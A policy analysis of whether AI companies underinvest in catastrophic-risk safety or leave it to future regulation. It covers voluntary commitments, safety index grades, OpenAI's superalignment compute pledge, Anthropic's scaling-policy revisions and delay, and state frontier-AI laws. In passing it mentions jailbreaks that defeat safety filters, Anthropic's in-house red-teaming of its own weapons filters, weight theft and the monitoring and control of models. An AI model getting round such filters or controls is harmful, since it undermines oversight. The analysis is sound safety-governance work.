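In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, then searched for documents the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed in 76% of cases, and the whole team settled the rest.

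The average score was between 52% and 54%, depending on the published version. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple, which signed a year later than most, came last at 13%.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies the weights has the model. The average score for this commitment was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but 17% is the figure that fits its scores for individual companies.)

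These scores measure only what companies disclosed about their conduct. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A company with excellent but secret security would score zero on securing model weights, even though secrecy is reasonable there because describing its defences could help a thief. Wang and colleagues add that the model-weight commitment is a poor fit for some signatories because they develop few models of their own.

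High scores can also be misleading. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio, but many of them made no models that produce either. Meta earned a point on child protection for its partnerships with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

Private statements from the companies add little information. In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute, asked signatories what they had done. Schrantz (2025) replied for Amazon in January that the company had tested its Nova models against a range of threats and worked with other firms on tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. The reply contained no test results, staff numbers or costs.

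Only one indicator came close to measuring resources. It required a company to identify a trust and safety team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act on risks. Only Google and Inflection met it, both because of their teams' authority rather than their budgets.

The scores also cannot show whether the promises changed anything, because nobody scored the companies before July 2023. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September. Wang and colleagues suspect the commitments fitted the first group's existing business practices better.

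A year after the first promises, Transformer published *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. In it, Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, said that most companies had technically met most commitments, but often weakly. OpenAI, for example, paid outsiders to report security flaws but excluded problems with the models themselves. Transformer also cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o in one week. A whistleblower said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. This haste suggests that OpenAI was responding to competition more than waiting for regulation.

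### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made more specific promises. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) required each company to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Each framework had to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. Each company promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risk it could not keep below those thresholds.

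The Seoul commitments let companies choose their own thresholds. The companies also promised "sufficient resources" for the work, without saying how much. Unlike the White House commitments, the Seoul ones do not expire when regulation takes effect.

The deadline made at least one promise easy to check. The nonprofit METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, listed the companies with published frameworks in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Ten of the original 16 were on the list in March 2025:

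| Framework | Original signatories |
|---|---|
| Published by the deadline | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |
| Draft by the deadline, full version in August 2025 | xAI |
| None by December 2025 | IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu (now Z.ai) |

Some companies published a framework without fulfilling their whole promise. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations' telecommunications agency, cites a tracker that found that six companies had complied fully, four had complied partly and six had fallen short. The Midas Project (2025), the watchdog group that made the tracker, listed Meta, Mistral and xAI among the companies that had not met every part.

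Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023, before the Seoul pledge. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in early February 2025, just before the deadline. Carmakers also left much of the work on their pledge until late, and neither pledge was legally binding. The EU's AI Act was law by February 2025, so some AI companies may also have been preparing for it, although its duties for these models had not yet taken effect.

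The number of companies with published frameworks stopped growing after the deadline. METR's December 2025 edition lists the same 12 companies as its March edition: the ten above plus Magic and Nvidia, neither of which was an original signatory. In 2026, Z.ai said it still had not published a framework.

Following a framework also costs much more than writing one. A company can publish a framework without hiring any safety researchers, and it bears the main cost only if a model reaches a threshold and the company has to hold it back.

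### Ratings of preparation for catastrophe

The most recent broad rating comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. It gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts graded nine companies. One set of grades, for "existential safety", covers a company's strategy for preventing extreme harm, its monitoring and control of its own models, its technical safety research and its support for outside researchers. The table compares the grades with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), from December:

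| Company | Overall, Dec 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Existential safety, Dec 2025 | Existential safety, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | D | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | D | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | F | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | F |
| xAI | D | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | – | F | – | F |

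The small changes in grades between editions mean little, because the institute added two indicators on current harms and the experts chose their own weights. The grades also reflect the institute's views to some extent, since one indicator is whether a company's leaders and staff have endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. Still, in both editions the leading three companies were ahead of the rest, and no company came close to a good grade for existential safety.

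The experts also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or abandoning promises to pause if their models approached a danger threshold. Some of the companies, including Anthropic in its revised safety policy, now make pausing conditional on what their competitors do. This suggests a collective action problem, which companies would face even if no government were considering regulation.

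The institute's comments on China come closest to describing companies that leave safety to the government. It says that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek owe their ratings largely to Chinese regulation, and that deferring entirely to government guidance would be "complete passivity" in the face of existential risk. The Chinese rules it cites require companies to remove illegal content and report it to the authorities, but they are not directly about catastrophic risk. These companies may be leaving catastrophic risk to the government in the everyday sense, but that alone does not show that they are deferring.

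### OpenAI's promise of computing power

OpenAI made the clearest promise about resources, separately from the White House and Seoul commitments. On 5 July 2023 it announced a "superalignment" team to work on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, one of the company's founders, and the researcher Jan Leike would lead it. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this problem over the next four years. Computing power is one of the largest costs of AI research, so this was in effect a promise about spending.

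OpenAI's promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered 20% of the computing power the company had in July 2023, not any it acquired later. If the company's computing power doubled every year, the promised amount would equal 10% of the total after one year and 2.5% after three.

In May 2024 Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that the team had never received anything close to the promised amount. According to his sources, OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. One source said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%, so it could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year.

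Leike and Sutskever had resigned a few days before the report, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". That August OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company. This promise was different because safety efforts could include work such as blocking abusive content in existing products.

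The people who left blamed commercial priorities, and chips were scarce at the time. None of these accounts includes waiting for regulation as a reason. Most come from people who had lost an argument inside the company and may not have known all of their leaders' reasons. But the simplest explanation is that OpenAI could not use the chips it gave to safety research to build or run products.

Staff numbers also fell. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of people at the company working on the long-term safety of highly capable AI had dropped from about 30 to about 16. His count left out many people who worked on the safety of current products.

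### What is known about spending now

US accounting rules require public companies such as Alphabet and Meta to report what they spend on research and development, but not how much of it goes to safety. Any such figure would also depend on what the company counted as safety. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could count the cost as safety spending or as product development.

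In its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies how many full-time technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Five companies answered the survey, but only Z.ai gave a number, "10+", and it described that team's work as immediate product safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but did not give their sizes. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which did not answer the survey.

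Some outside funding is public. Google told the Brennan Center that the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had joined with philanthropists to start an AI Safety Fund with $10 million for independent researchers. In its survey answers, OpenAI said its nonprofit arm, the OpenAI Foundation, had made an initial commitment of $25 billion to health and "AI resilience". In March 2026 the foundation promised to invest at least $1 billion of this within a year, with AI resilience as a core area. It is unclear how much will go towards preventing catastrophes, since the money also covers other causes. The foundation's money is also separate from any spending by OpenAI on making its own models safer.

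Published research gives another rough measure. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams found 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found few or no papers on some subjects, including risks from interactions between many AI systems, and did not expect companies' incentives to study these subjects to grow much. These gaps are consistent with companies favouring research that also improves their products. But a count of papers doesn't measure what the research cost or how much work the companies kept secret.

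### How much would be enough

Even with good figures on spending, we could not tell whether companies underinvest without an estimate of S*, the amount that would be best for society. The economist Charles Jones offers one in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from the coronavirus pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its annual output to reduce a risk of death of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI over the next decade is at least that large.

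Jones then uses the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people will pay to reduce small risks of death. If the value is $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than annual US output per person, which is about $86,000.

The answer also depends on whether spending reduces the risk, which Jones treats as uncertain in his model. For most of the values he considers, he finds that the United States should spend at least 1% of its output each year, or about $300 billion, on reducing the risk. This figure doesn't count the benefit to future generations, which would raise it.

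Spending 1% of output on reducing AI risk would come to about $860 per person. If a life is valued at $10 million, this is worth paying if it lowers each person's chance of dying that year by about 1 in 11,600. If AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone over ten years, or about 0.1% a year, the spending would have to remove about 9% of the risk. If the risk were ten times smaller, the spending would have to remove nearly all of it.

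Someone who accepts the risk estimate could still reject Jones's conclusion. Researchers may not know how to turn $300 billion a year into safer AI, especially at short notice, and money spent badly would not reduce the risk. A company could also spend on safety by postponing a profitable model, which would lose it income without requiring it to hire anyone. This would be similar to the pandemic figure, which is mostly lost economic activity.

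Jones's figure is for the whole country, so it does not show what any one company should spend, and governments might pay for much of it. But it is 300 times the minimum the OpenAI Foundation promised for a year, and 30,000 times the initial AI Safety Fund. Even if Jones's estimate were ten times too high, the publicly known sums would fall far short. Companies' internal budgets could narrow this gap, but closing it would take total spending of tens of billions of dollars a year. Underinvestment is therefore likely, though nobody can measure it precisely.

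### Evidence about motive

Evidence that AI companies underinvest in safety doesn't establish why they do. Testing directly whether they are leaving catastrophic risk to future regulation would require spending figures over time, which no frontier developer has published. Wang and colleagues measured disclosure only once, and the Future of Life Institute's grades combine spending with transparency, governance and policy positions.

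The low scores for protecting model weights best fit deferral, since strong protection can require permanent changes to data centres and also serves a company's own interests. But the scores could also be low because companies keep their security measures secret, or because some of the companies included have few models to protect.

In January 2025 President Trump revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI, making federal rules less likely. If companies had been deferring because they expected such rules, some should then have done more, but no new company appeared on METR's list between March and December. This is weak evidence against deferral, because a framework costs little and four of the six original signatories without one are based outside the United States. EU and California rules were also approaching, so companies still faced the prospect of regulation.

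At the time, Leike blamed the priority given to products, and companies that weakened their promises to pause cited competitors. Neither explanation involves future regulation. Companies have an incentive to blame rivals, since that sounds better than saying safety costs too much. However, they could just as easily have blamed uncertainty about future rules, which would also have sounded respectable.

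Companies could settle much of the question by publishing what they have spent each year since 2022 on a few clearly defined precautions, such as model security or safety research. Expectations of federal regulation rose in 2023 and fell in 2025, so the figures could show whether spending dipped and then recovered, as it would if companies were leaving precautions to future regulation.

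## Anthropic's safety policy and its turn to industry-wide recommendations

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023 and has revised it eight times since. In February 2026 it dropped the framework's central, though implied, promise to stop developing a model it could not make safe enough. It now argues that some precautions make sense only if every frontier developer takes them. Holden Karnofsky, who led the February revision, has explained his reasons, including what he hoped for and expected from governments.

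### The original policy

Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic tested its models against capability thresholds. Each threshold described an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as helping someone with a basic scientific education make a biological weapon. A model that crossed a threshold needed a matching set of safeguards, which Anthropic called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3 includes automatic filters that block dangerous requests and answers, along with extra protection for the model's weights.

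Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. If the safeguards were not ready in time, Anthropic was to pause.

The policy always had an escape clause, and Anthropic widened it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, reports that in 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic promised to press the US government to regulate the risk.

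Under the 2023 version, Anthropic probably could not have skipped the pause just because a rival was about to release a model that had no filters and could help people make biological weapons. The 2024 version could have allowed it. The pause had become a conditional commitment, a promise to take a precaution only if competitors take it too or the law requires it of everyone.

Williams and Freund think Anthropic nevertheless gave the impression that the pause was binding, and failed to correct it. Karnofsky accepts that the company is responsible for this impression. He helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, and says a voluntary pause was never a main aim. He wanted the policies to make companies work harder on safeguards and to try out practices that governments could later require.

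Anthropic also adjusted its standards as it began applying them. In May 2025, the month it first put ASL-3 protections in place, it decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees with access to the weights. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which includes a log of earlier changes, explains that the main danger at that level was large numbers of people getting help with weapons, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the filters) than through theft. The argument is reasonable, but the change also made the standard easier to meet just when the company had to meet it.

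### What version 3.0 changed

In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The main changes were these:

| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Implied if the required safeguards are not ready, with an exception for careless rivals | Promised only in two situations that depend on rivals |
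| ASL-3 protections | Required | Kept whatever rivals do |
| Security against state-backed thieves | Part of the next safety level | Recommended to the whole industry |
| Models that could automate AI research | Anthropic must show that it has made the risks acceptable | Anthropic plans research, monitoring and reports, and recommends that all developers make a "strong argument" for safety |
| Public reporting | Mainly on individual models | Reports on overall risk every three to six months, and a list of safety goals |

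The change in security is the most relevant to deferral. RAND, a research institute, ranks protection for model weights on a five-level scale. Anthropic thinks the most dangerous models will need roughly level 4, which Williams and Freund describe as protection against theft by state-level attackers. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to meet this standard itself, although it never defined the standard clearly. Under the new policy, Anthropic only recommends the standard for the industry as a whole.

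Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations. Version 3.0 of its safety policy defines such a model as one that could compress two years of AI progress into one year. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until it can match them.

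This does not cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is when a company is under the most pressure to cut its own precautions. In that case, Anthropic promises to explain its decision rather than to delay. If it goes ahead partly because other companies' models already make the world dangerous, it must say how its safeguards compare with theirs and what it has done to encourage regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must also approve the decision.

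Anthropic promised at Seoul to hold back any model whose risk exceeded the company's own thresholds, and that promise did not depend on what competitors did. The new position is hard to reconcile with it.

The policy also defines catastrophic risk more broadly than California's law does, with no threshold for deaths or damage. Anthropic uses the term for the most severe potential harms from AI, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems.

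In return for the weaker promise, Anthropic offers more information. Its Risk Reports cover models that it uses only internally if they pose significantly greater risks than its public ones. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists safety goals that are public but not binding. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met one goal in October, almost three months early. That goal was to find ways past its own filters for chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic chooses these goals and judges its own progress, so meeting them early could mean that it worked fast or that it set easy goals.

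Anthropic has revised the policy four more times. In the first revision, in April 2026, it clarified that it remains free to pause in any circumstances. In version 3.4, which took effect in July, Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" to improve safety even where the policy does not require it. This is a statement of intent, and the two situations in which Anthropic promises a delay are unchanged except for a new definition of "highly capable". Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page, on 2 December.

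### Hoping for a pause

Karnofsky's description of the work on the next safety level is the closest thing in the record to an admission of deferral. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well need protection from state-backed thieves within two years. He saw no plausible way to achieve this in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. The company could either gamble on long shots that would probably waste effort, or improve security step by step and hope that slower AI progress or a pause brought by regulation would keep it from having to meet the standard soon.

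Like a scrubber, such security is expensive and hard to undo, so companies are most likely to postpone this kind of precaution. But Anthropic was deferring only if it would have spent more had it expected no rule, and nothing in Karnofsky's account suggests that it would have. Even with no prospect of a regulated pause, it would have faced a standard it thought it could not meet and feared falling behind. A pause would not have made early security work useless, as a rule requiring different equipment might, because it would have given the company more time to finish that work.

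Karnofsky also thought strong regulation was unlikely. In the two-period model, a rule a company thinks is unlikely has little effect on what it spends today. Anthropic may have hoped that regulation would free it from a promise it could not keep, but that is different from holding back because it expected regulation.

Anthropic's later security research also fits poorly with the idea that it is leaving catastrophic risk to future regulation. Anthropic (2026) announced in April that it had launched several "moonshot" research projects to explore unconventional ways to reach unprecedented levels of security. It started this work soon after it stopped promising to reach such levels. It has not published what the projects cost, so they may be small.

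### Promises that were meant to become law

Karnofsky had hoped that companies' policies would shape regulation. If governments were willing to act, they could make the safeguards companies had already adopted the legal minimum. Otherwise, voluntary policies might be the best protection available.

This partly worked. According to Williams and Freund, safety frameworks were a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the European Union. But Karnofsky says that governments have not come close to requiring particular ambitious safeguards, or a pause when those safeguards are missing.

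Some defenders of version 3.0 go further and argue that the original policies depended on turning into regulation, that this is now very unlikely, and that Anthropic therefore has to rely on transparency. On this reading, the prospect of regulation made Anthropic willing to promise more, and it promised less as regulation became less likely. This is the opposite of leaving risk to future regulation. Similarly, DuPont nearly stopped its research on CFC substitutes when the threat of regulation receded.

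Anthropic's case only partly resembles DuPont's. DuPont cut its research, whereas Anthropic withdrew a promise about future models and did not lower any safeguard already in place. If the promise did depend on the prospect of regulation, Anthropic should become more willing to restore it now that the November elections have made a federal law more likely. It had not done so by early December, but a month is too short for a fair test.

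Karnofsky adds that officials find it much easier to require what developers already do than what nobody has tried. Companies that dislike regulation could therefore avoid adopting safeguards that might later become mandatory, but Karnofsky wants the law to require safeguards that prove practical.

### Anthropic's own reasons

Karnofsky denies that fading hopes of regulation prompted the change. He does not see the poor prospects for regulation as new, and he had been pushing for a revision since February 2025. His main reason is that the old policy set unrealistic targets, which distorted the company's work. Announcing that a model had crossed the next threshold could have forced Anthropic to pause, so there was enormous pressure to conclude that it had not.

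The decision on Claude Opus 4.6 shows how much could depend on such a judgement. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that the model had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, which Williams and Freund describe as fully doing the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic admitted that crossing it was becoming harder to rule out, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its safety policy removed that threshold and kept only a much higher one. Karnofsky says he does not think the company made unreasonable calls. A sceptic could reply that it dropped the threshold just as its models were about to cross it.

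In the policy itself, Anthropic gives a different main reason, a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. The company says this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Karnofsky does not quite agree with this description. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity, and he doubts that better coordination would solve the problem. If he is right, a voluntary agreement would fail even if most developers wanted it, because some would prefer to keep racing. Only a rule that also bound those developers would work.

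He denies that regulation prompted the change, but he also says that the case for strict promises might be different if governments were willing to treat AI like nuclear power and slow it down as much as safety required. Weak political support was therefore one reason the old promise looked unreasonable to him, even if it did not determine when Anthropic changed it. But a company that gives up a precaution because it expects no adequate rule is not leaving the risk to future regulators.

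Karnofsky works for Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, so he has a personal interest in defending the company. But some of what he says is awkward for it. He says its policy created pressure to underestimate risk, and he agrees that safety cannot be left to the companies.

Williams and Freund accept that the collective action problem is real, and think it better to admit that a promise will not be kept than to pretend otherwise. But they argue that if only strong regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign for it harder than it had by early 2026. They also suggest that the company could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum staff or budget for its safety goals. That would have cost far less than a pause and given outsiders one of the spending figures that developers do not publish.

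Anthropic has since asked for stronger rules. In June 2026, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for governments to have the power to block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic is preparing policy proposals on the speed of AI research.

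In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a federal law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and limits on how fast companies use AI to build better AI. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that obeying such a law should not shield a company from lawsuits. A company seeking a mild federal law to replace stricter rules would be unlikely to ask for state freedom or continued liability. These proposals answer part of the GovAI criticism, though Anthropic's lobbying and political donations are a better guide to how hard it is trying to get them adopted.

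### Similar clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Other leading developers had made some of their promises conditional before Anthropic's 2026 revision. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

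Google DeepMind had taken a step similar to Anthropic's a year earlier. In the February 2025 version of its framework, it described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do little for society unless every relevant company adopted them. It said its own adoption of the framework's measures might depend on what others did.

OpenAI's clause sets strict requirements and allows the company to lower them after a rival has acted. Since February 2026, Anthropic has made more modest promises, which it will raise only if it has a clear lead or its rivals are careful. When nobody knows what competitors are doing, Anthropic's approach requires less of the company than OpenAI's does. This situation is common because companies keep their most advanced models and much of their security secret.

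The conditions in all three companies' policies concern competitors, and none lets a company postpone a safeguard because a law is coming. This fits competition better than deferral to future regulation, although a company that was waiting for a law would have little reason to say so in a public policy.

### Precautions that no law required

Anthropic's ASL-3 protections show that a voluntary policy can change what a company does. Anthropic introduced them in May 2025, when no law in force required them, because it could no longer make a good enough case that its newest model would not help people make chemical or biological weapons. Nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

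The filters required work from many parts of the company. Staff had to build them into products, keep them cheap to run, deal with harmless requests that the filters blocked, and decide which customers could have exemptions. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without something like the policy, but he is less sure that the result was worth the effort.

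The EU's duties for developers of the most capable models were due to begin three months later, so the prospect of a rule may have encouraged Anthropic to add these safeguards. But Anthropic had already described its plans for them in October 2024, and a company that wanted to wait for the EU's requirements could have delayed its new model or argued that the risk was still low. The filters also fit the two-period model's account of when a firm acts early, since any law on biological misuse would probably accept them.

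The Chinese developer Moonshot took a different precaution in October 2026, when it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model still far outperformed its predecessor, which had scored 33%. Moonshot published the weights in November. Users can remove filters from a model they run themselves, so changing what it learns is one of the few precautions that can still work after its release.

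Both companies' actions show that developers sometimes accept a burden without waiting for a law, at least when the safeguard is feasible and leaves them with a competitive product, but they don't establish that voluntary precautions are adequate.

### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts on its users' intentions and on human values. This delay was harder to reconcile with the company's own argument about competition. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco,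 2026) reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models.

Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that he called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic was therefore slowing down without a clear lead, which its policy gives as one reason to do so. Karnofsky had written in February that he did not believe any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this one. The policy did not require the delay, so he was strictly correct, but Anthropic proved more willing to act alone than its argument for version 3.0 implied.

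The delay may also have hurt Anthropic less than it seems. Its shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, so investors do not appear to have seen the delay as a serious loss. The six-week delay was also far shorter than the years Karnofsky thought full protection from state-backed thieves might take. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate", but grants that the company sometimes does the right thing when this hurts it in the short term, and says that it sometimes does not.

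Anthropic spent more on precautions that a federal law might cover, even though such a law had become more likely after the Democrats' victory in early November. A company that was leaving these precautions to future regulation would have had a reason to spend less, so the timing is evidence against deferral. Amodei presented Anthropic's actions as first steps towards following the law he was proposing, which would make its early work more likely to count towards compliance.

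But other things had changed besides the elections. Amodei had called for a slowdown in September, partly because AI had been advancing much faster since the summer. Several safety researchers had broken with Anthropic, and more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Any of these could have led to the delay even if the prospects for regulation had not changed.

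Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reports that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models internal. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases.

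A company that withholds a finished model gives something up for safety, but it can still use the model to build a more powerful one, which may help it in the AI race and add to the danger. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

Anthropic has begun to address this risk with a waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making later models more capable. Nolan reports that Amodei wants a similar waiting period across the industry, of perhaps 60 to 90 days, for significantly more powerful models. The wait Anthropic is willing to adopt on its own is about a sixth to a quarter as long.

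In the everyday sense, Anthropic is leaving the other 46 to 76 days to future regulation. But this is deferral only if Anthropic would wait longer than 14 days without the prospect of a law. More likely, it stops at 14 because it loses ground to rivals with each extra day, a disadvantage that a law binding every company would largely remove.

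## The California and New York laws on frontier AI

The longer waiting period that Amodei wants would need a law that binds every developer. California's law on frontier AI took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, but neither limits how companies develop or release their models. Both mainly require large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. California's legislature passed a much stricter bill in 2024, but the governor vetoed it.

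### The bill California's governor vetoed

State senator Scott Wiener introduced the stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). Before training such a model, a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards and a way to shut the model down completely. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or enable critical harm. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk.

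Developers would also have had to hire outside auditors. A new state board would have set the auditing standards and updated the definition of a covered model. If a model caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent risk to the public, its developer could have owed a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or up to 30% for a repeat offence. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, the maximum penalties would have been $100 million and $300 million.

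The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that its requirements did not depend on whether a company used a model in a high-risk setting. But he wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

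### What the companies said

In an August 2024 letter to Wiener, OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and argued that the federal government should regulate frontier AI instead, partly because the subject affects national security. A few weeks earlier, it had endorsed a Senate bill that would have given the US AI Safety Institute a permanent legal basis. The institute would have written voluntary standards for companies, so the bill would have imposed no duties comparable to SB 1047's.

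Google and Meta also opposed SB 1047. Anthropic asked for changes. After Wiener accepted many of them, Anthropic wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

Wiener's second bill, SB 53, was much narrower. Anthropic supported it in a letter quoted by the Assembly committee, writing that frontier AI safety is "ideally addressed at the federal level" but that AI would keep advancing without agreement in Washington. Its support for a state law on these grounds suggests that it was not leaving safety to Congress.

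OpenAI opposed SB 53 too. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with California's rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. The final law contains a much narrower version. California can let a company meet its incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule, but only if that rule is at least as strict.

The committee's lists of registered supporters and opponents do not include OpenAI, Google, Meta or Microsoft. But three trade groups opposed SB 53 unless the legislature amended it: the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. Google and Meta belong to the last of these.

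In their joint letter, the groups objected that the bill's main duties depended on a developer's revenue, even though a small company can build a dangerous model. They also wanted stronger protection for trade secrets and at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. In the passages the committee quotes, the groups do not ask California to wait for Congress.

A company's call for a federal law is weak evidence that it leaves catastrophic risk to future regulation, because the call shows which government the company wants to regulate AI, not what it spends on that risk in the meantime. OpenAI's position in 2024 looks more like an attempt to avoid strict rules, since the company opposed a bill with binding duties and endorsed one without them.

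### What the two laws require

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. New York's RAISE Act originally differed from it in several ways, but the amendments of March 2026 brought the two laws close together. The table compares them with the vetoed bill, using the text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amendments:

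| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (since January 2026) | RAISE Act (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Who has the main duties | Developers of these models | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Before training | Cybersecurity safeguards and a way to shut the model down | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |
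| Before release | No release if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a summary of risk assessments | Publish a summary of risk assessments |
| Outside audits | Yes | No | No |
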